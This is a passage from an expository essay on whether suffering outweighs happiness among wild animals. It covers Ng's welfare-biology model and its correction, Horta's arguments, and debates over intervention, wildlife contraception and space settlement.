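where E′ and S′ are the extra feeling from one more unit of cost. If the two functions have the same shape, with diminishing returns, and n is greater than one, selection spends less on each failure than on each success. A failure therefore hurts less than a success pleases, and the gap grows with n. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species. He thought that the greater number of failures would more than make up for it, and concluded, with the help of a diagram, that total suffering, nS, exceeds total enjoyment, E. This is his Buddhist premise.

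Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that it does not follow. Suppose that feeling grows as cost to the power a, where a lies between zero and one so that returns diminish. The condition for the optimum then works out as

E = n^(a/(1−a)) × S

Their counterexample sets a at 3/4, which makes E equal to n³S. With eight failures per success, total enjoyment is 512S and total suffering is 8S, so enjoyment is 64 times suffering. If a is 1/4, total enjoyment is 2S and suffering is four times enjoyment. If a is 1/2, the two totals are equal. All three functions satisfy Ng's original assumptions.

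Ng's conclusion does follow under a stricter condition, that the square of each function also has diminishing returns. Since n equals S′/E′, nS is greater than E exactly when S × S′ is greater than E × E′. Each of these products is half the slope of a squared function. Under the stricter condition, that slope falls as resources increase. Selection allocates fewer resources to suffering, so the slope is steeper on the suffering side.

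Nobody knows whether real feelings meet the stricter condition. Groff and Ng tried a logarithmic function, because people notice differences in proportion to size. For example, they can tell a 10 cm line from an 11 cm one, but not a 100 cm line from a 101 cm one. Even then, the balance between suffering and enjoyment depends on an animal's resource budget for feelings. When failures vastly outnumber successes, suffering exceeds enjoyment if the budget is large, but the reverse is true if it is small. A larger budget might correspond to more intense experience, but Groff and Ng are unsure how to interpret it. They recommend remaining agnostic about the balance until someone can measure the resources that feelings require.

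Horta's argument does not depend on Ng's proof. In 2010 he cited Ng on reproductive strategies and clutch sizes, and he reasons from how young animals live and die, whatever resources their feelings require. Ng also made a simpler argument of this kind, that an animal probably has a bad life if it starves or is caught by a predator before it can mate. In a talk on the 2019 paper, Groff said that the correction does not directly challenge this simpler argument, which Horta shares.

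The correction still matters to Horta because it removes what looked like independent support for his conclusion. Groff and Ng name his papers among those that cite the 1995 article while claiming that suffering prevails. According to Groff's plain-language summary, the corrected model also implies that suffering should become less severe as it becomes more likely. If 99% of one species die young and 50% of another, each early death should involve less suffering in the first species. This raises a difficulty for Horta, whose cod calculations do not adjust for it. Replying to the summary, Tomasik wrote that he had always considered Ng's proof extremely weak evidence, and Groff agreed that arguments of this sort deserve little weight.

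### When frequent suffering stays severe

Lukas Gloor (2026), in *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, calls the idea that suffering becomes milder when it is common the "Evening Out Argument". He finds it plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for protecting an injured leg. But he denies that a high death rate alone is enough to make suffering milder. Most baby sea turtles die, yet those that survive may live for another 50 to 80 years and need their limbs throughout. All breeding turtles are descended from survivors that could benefit from learning through pain, and Gloor sees no reason why selection would prevent turtles from feeling pain until the dangerous early stage is over.

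A cod larva falls between the two. Like the turtle, it may live for years, but a hatchling turtle already has the limbs it will use as an adult, while the larva's body and nervous system have not yet reached their adult form. Whatever it could learn from an injury in its first week might therefore be of little use later.

Gloor's point about hunger applies more directly to the larva. Pain after an injury can teach an animal something and is no longer needed once the animal has learned it, but hunger has to keep an animal looking for food however often it has been hungry before. An animal that got used to hunger would stop feeding, so selection would not weaken the signal merely because hunger is common. If larvae are sentient, this is a reason to doubt that starvation, the largest cause of early death in the tuna model, has become mild through being frequent. It does not show how intense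 their hunger is, and the signal has no further use once a larva is too weak to feed.

Selection may also fail to remove suffering that serves no purpose. Gloor mentions internal parasites, which the host can do nothing about, and arthritis, which often develops after an animal has bred. He argues that an animal in chronic pain can still reproduce, while one in permanent bliss would stop doing what it needs to survive. He does not conclude that suffering prevails, and advises people either to stay uncertain or to study the lives of representative animals. Arthritis and long-lasting infections mostly affect animals that have survived infancy, so they affect h, the wellbeing of adults, for which Horta gives no figure in either of his cod calculations.

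## Intervention, research and the long-term future, 2010 to 2026

Even if suffering prevails in nature, it doesn't follow that anyone should do something about it. Someone could accept all of Horta's biological claims and still object that animals do not count morally, that ecosystems matter more, or that any attempt to help would do more harm than good. Horta responds to all three objections in his 2015 paper.

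### Speciesism and the duty to help

Horta argues against speciesism that anyone who wants to deny animals full moral consideration has to name a criterion that all humans meet and no other animal does. Reasoning ability fails this test because babies and some people with intellectual disabilities have less of it than many animals. Relationships fail too, because some humans have nobody who feels solidarity with them. Membership of the human species would pass, but Horta denies that this alone is a reason to care less about other animals. He thinks what matters is whether our decisions can benefit or harm a being, and they can do both to any sentient animal.

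Even if animals' suffering matters, people might have a duty only to avoid causing it. Horta needs a duty to relieve suffering that nobody caused. Sandler and Palmer (2025), in *The emerging movement against wild animal suffering and its potential implications*, illustrate the usual argument for such a duty with a hiker who finds an injured, dehydrated stranger. Most people think the hiker should help, although he did nothing to cause the injury. If he instead finds a tortoise stuck on its back, he can save it with even less effort. Anyone who sees a duty only in the first case has to explain the difference without appealing to species.

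Some philosophers explain it through relationships. Sandler and Palmer note that people may owe more to animals they keep or have dealt with than to wild ones, much as they owe more to friends than to strangers. This view is reasonable, but it mostly limits how much people must give up for wild animals, and it is hard to see how it could justify walking past the tortoise.

### Ecosystems and individuals

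Environmental ethicists such as Holmes Rolston and J. Baird Callicott find value in species and ecosystems as well as in individuals. Horta accepts that the interactions that make up an ecosystem also cause the suffering, and the strongest form of the ethicists' position starts from this fact. Hunger and predation shaped the gazelle's speed and limit the number of gazelles. On this view, the pain is bad for the gazelle, but someone who values wild gazelles and their grassland cannot treat hunger and predation as faults to remove, because removing them would destroy the system that produces gazelles.

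Horta objects that holists, who value the whole above its members, don't apply this reasoning to people. Humans alter ecosystems far more than other animals do, so a consistent holist would have to support drastic limits on human activity and even mass killing. Since holists reject this, Horta concludes that they combine holism with speciesism.

Callicott answers this charge by arguing that people belong to several communities at once, from the family to the whole community of living things, and that duties to the closer ones usually come first. This explains why he would not sacrifice people for a forest, but not why the suffering of wild animals should count for little compared with the forest's health, since the animals also belong to the community of living things.

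Horta also argues that even if ecosystems have value, the suffering of trillions of animals must outweigh it at some point. A pluralist, who thinks that many different things matter, could agree but deny that we have reached that point. In *Concern for Wild Animal Suffering and Environmental Ethics*, Horta (2018) argues more modestly that environmentalists already intervene to restore habitats, so they don't object to intervention as such. They also care mostly about places that humans have changed little, which gives them no reason to oppose helping animals in cities or on intensively farmed land.

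### Why the balance matters for action

Horta sees reason to reduce wild animal suffering whether or not it outweighs happiness. Many people, however, oppose intervention because they believe animals already benefit from the way nature works. If suffering prevails, there is no such benefit to protect by leaving nature alone.

The balance of suffering and happiness also matters for particular decisions. Browning and Veit distinguish actions that improve animals' lives from actions that change how many animals exist. Curing a sick deer is good for the deer whether or not most wild animals have good lives, but whether a new forest is good for the animals that will live in it depends on what their lives are like.

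Horta supports intervention only where it reduces harm overall. He wants research into how to do this, but he thinks it matters even more for people to believe they should help wild animals. For now, he therefore asks advocates to argue against speciesism, tell people how much suffering there is in nature, and spread the idea that intervention is justified.

### The logic of the logger

If most wild animals have net-negative lives, cutting down a forest might seem to do good by preventing more such lives. Browning and Veit call this reasoning the "logic of the logger", a term they take from the philosophers Tyler John and Jeff Sebo.

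One reply is that destroying habitats for the animals' sake could have bad side effects. Clearing land can favour fast-breeding species over slow-breeding ones, which would mean more early deaths. People who destroy habitats for this reason might also come to treat animals worse in general. Both effects are plausible, but they depend on the case. For example, the first is less likely if the land becomes a car park, which supports few animals of any kind.

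Another reply is that loggers kill and displace animals already living in the forest, and that the duty not to harm them is stronger than any duty to prevent bad lives. This rules out logging, whatever grows back afterwards, but still allows methods that prevent births without injuring any animals.

Browning and Veit prefer improving animals' lives to preventing them. Suppose that 1,000 animals would each have a life worth −1. Preventing those lives removes 1,000 units of net suffering, while raising each life to +1 improves the total by 2,000. But if the attempt to improve them has only a 40% chance of success and otherwise changes nothing, its expected gain is 800, which is less than the gain from prevention. Nobody yet knows how to achieve such an improvement for a whole forest.

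Sandler and Palmer use this to object to the whole project. If wild animals' lives are so bad, if nobody can improve them, and if welfare takes priority over environmental values, then the massive loss of wild vertebrates over the past fifty years looks like a good thing. Horta can reply that people will be able to improve these lives, but the strength of that reply depends largely on whether they will.

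### Whether ecosystems are too complex

Delon and Purves argued in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* (2018) that the problem is probably intractable. Katz (2025), in *The Ethical Implications of Wild Animal Suffering for Conservation and Wildlife Management*, sets out their reasoning. Ecologists have no tested models of what a large intervention would do. Species depend on one another, so a change to one population affects others, and a loss of diversity could tip an ecosystem into a different state. Climate change makes these effects harder to predict. Katz adds that even if people could forecast animal numbers perfectly, they would still be unsure which species are sentient and how much each can suffer.

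Horta has used the wolves of Yellowstone as an example. People wiped them out and later brought them back, and the effects spread to so many species that, as Katz reports, nobody can say whether wolves make animals' lives there better or worse overall.

Helping on a small scale avoids most of these risks, but it may not achieve much. A rescued animal competes with others for the same food. Katz compares this with feeding stray cats, which lets the population grow until food is short again, whereas neutering them reduces the competition.

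Horta and Terán (2023), in *Reducing Wild Animal Suffering Effectively*, answer sceptics with examples of help already under way, including rescues from extreme weather, vaccination, and projects for animals that live alongside people. They draw on a survey of several hundred scholars and students in the natural sciences by the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics. According to Animal Ethics' *A new academic paper responds to objections against helping wild animals* (2023), the survey suggests that scientists would support such work. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to start a research programme, but it is weaker evidence that the work reduces suffering overall. Katz thinks that rescues from bad weather, among other measures, merely shift the competition.

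The sceptics may also be demanding more of efforts to help wild animals than people demand of other projects. Saving human lives changes how much land people farm and how many fish they catch, which affects vast numbers of animals, yet hardly anyone expects a hospital to calculate these effects before treating patients. Someone who demands a full ecological forecast before fitting windows that birds can see, but not before building a hospital, is applying a double standard. Both projects have uncertain effects on animals, and the comparison doesn't show that either is good for them on balance.

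*Wild Animal Suffering Is Not Intractable* (2026), published in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, proposes a way to act despite the uncertainty. It argues that research for the distant future is not enough, because animals are suffering now, and that an intervention can be justified if it promises large benefits at relatively small ecological risk. As Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering?* explains, the proposal marks down interventions that disturb an ecosystem, since disturbance tends to favour animals that breed fast and die young. It also adds a penalty for damage that nobody can undo. Katz's thesis expresses this penalty as a formula:

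expected welfare = W − λ × I

W is the expected benefit to animals, λ is the risk of irreversible change, and I is the future benefit that such a change would rule out. If W is 100 and I is 500, a 10% risk leaves an expected gain of 50, while a 30% risk produces an expected loss of 50. Katz admits that there isn't enough data to estimate I, so for now people would have to guess.

Even when its inputs are guesses, the rule excludes some proposals, such as wiping out most predators. Katz is more hopeful about eliminating the warble fly, whose larvae burrow through the flesh of cattle and deer, because few other species depend on it. He also suggests trials on islands and vaccination against the worst diseases. One candidate for vaccination is chronic wasting disease, which takes 15 to 34 months to kill a deer.

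But a deer that escapes the disease will die of something else, and a growing herd may run short of food. In the discussion of *Improving wild animal welfare reliably*, an online post about Katz's proposals, the wild-animal-welfare researcher Mal Graham suggests choosing populations that predators keep well below the number the food supply can support. Removing a disease would then cause little extra starvation, and for the intervention to help, dying of the disease would only have to be worse than being killed by a predator. But Graham notes that chronic wasting disease often keeps deer numbers down, which makes Katz's example less promising.

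### Wildlife contraception

Contraception directly reduces the surplus of young. Eckerström Liedholm, Hecht and Elliott (2024), in *Improving wild animal welfare through contraception*, note that wildlife managers already use it to control populations, though most research on its welfare effects has focused on harmful side effects. They also expect it to have benefits. A treated female spends less energy on breeding, and any young she still has compete with fewer siblings. As the population falls, each animal, treated or not, has more food and shelter. Extra food alone would not have this lasting effect, as the example of the stray cats shows.

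If female deer have six fawns each in a lifetime, the formula from the first section, s = 2/F, implies that one fawn in three survives to breed in a stable population. If contraception lowers the average to four, the population shrinks until reduced competition allows one in two to survive. For every 1,000 breeding adults, the number of young that die before breeding then drops from 2,000 to 1,000.

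Some evidence supports parts of this process. Eckerström Liedholm and colleagues cite studies in which contraception improved the body condition of horses, Soay sheep, rabbits and white-tailed deer, and others in which fewer births led to higher survival. Juveniles seem to gain most from reduced competition. But few studies have directly tested whether welfare improves, and better body condition doesn't guarantee better welfare.

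The benefits also depend on the species. African wild dogs and meerkats rely on cooperation and may do worse in smaller groups. Fewer births may not leave the survivors with more food where predators or a shortage of nest sites limit the population. Some animals may put the energy they save into fighting over mates.

The method is also hardest to apply to the animals at the centre of Horta's argument. If a bullfrog lays 3,000 eggs instead of 6,000, the share that survive to breed rises only from one in 3,000 to one in 1,500. Halving early deaths would be a large gain if tadpoles suffer, but nearly all of them would still die before breeding. Nobody can inject the world's frogs and fish, so some writers propose genetic engineering to lower their fertility. Katz thinks releasing ordinary gene drives, which spread an engineered gene through a wild population, would be far too risky today, but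 he would consider contained trials of versions that die out or stay local.

The prevalence of disvalue also matters here. If the deer had good lives before, contraception reduces their number but improves the lives of those that remain, and on some views of population ethics the loss of the additional lives could outweigh the gain. There is no such loss if most of the fawns it prevents would have had bad lives.

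### A research field and its critics

For years after Ng proposed welfare biology, few scientists took it up. Horta (2018), in *Promoting Welfare Biology as the Study of Wild Animal Suffering*, argued for it at a London conference of effective altruists, who look for the ways of helping others that do the most good. He pointed to rabies vaccination, which has spared many wild animals although its main purpose was to protect people and pets. In a strategy paper, Animal Ethics advised researchers to set aside foundational questions for now and concentrate on practical topics such as vaccination and extreme weather.

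Sandler and Palmer credit effective altruists with much of the field's growth. Effective altruist organisations fund research on wild animals because, they argue, these animals far outnumber farmed ones, have low welfare and receive little attention. Studies of vaccines or contraception would be worth having even if the claim about low welfare were false.

Sandler and Palmer, writing for conservationists, think that the movement could change the purpose of conservation. Many conservationists already accept limits on how they treat individual animals. Compassionate conservation, for example, asks them to avoid killing, but it keeps the protection of species and ecosystems as the goal. If animal welfare became the goal, managers would have to ask whether a nature reserve benefits the animals in it, and whether reintroducing a species is right if it means more suffering.

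Sandler and Palmer review several objections to this change without defending it. One is that people who redesign nature for animals' benefit claim to know what is best for them, and may repeat the overconfidence behind earlier ecological disasters. Advocates often respond to worries about side effects by proposing to change whole systems, but a system in which animals no longer hunt or compete might be more like a very large zoo than an ecosystem. This criticism applies to the most ambitious plans, such as genetically altering predators to eat plants. It has little force against projects on the scale of a vaccine, which are most of what advocates propose for the near future.

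### Taking animals to other worlds

In a 2018 paper on environmental ethics, Horta suggests that environmentalists and people concerned about wild animals might both oppose turning deserts green. A green desert would support many more animals, which would add to total suffering if most of them had bad lives. Settling another planet raises the same question on a far larger scale. If settlers stocked a lifeless sea with cod, they would also bring about the millions of larvae that die for every fish that grows up. Settlers who lived in sealed buildings and grew crops might bring almost no wild animals.

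Whether suffering prevails among wild animals matters to longtermists, who regard effects on the far future as a leading moral concern today. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill considers it plausible, though uncertain, that wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing. If so, he says, the growth of the human population has been good from the animals' point of view, because it has left fewer of them. He calls this conclusion "dizzying". Human expansion into space could have the opposite effect, because it might create wild animals instead of displacing them.

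Horta's *Making a Stand for Animals* (2022), a book for general readers, also considers the future of animals. Lukas Gloor, who doubts that evolution makes suffering mild when it is common, thinks the net balance in nature hardly affects long-term priorities. One reason to agree is that people able to build an ecosystem on another planet could choose what to put in it. They could leave out the species with the most early deaths, or bring no animals, and they could see a reason to do so without knowing whether suffering prevails on Earth. But they would have to care what happens to the animals, and Horta asks for this change in attitudes first.

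The balance of suffering and happiness among wild animals would matter more if future settlers wanted to copy Earth's ecosystems. Even then, Katz's concern with irreversible change would favour waiting, because settlers could add animals to a barren planet later but might never be able to remove them once they had spread.
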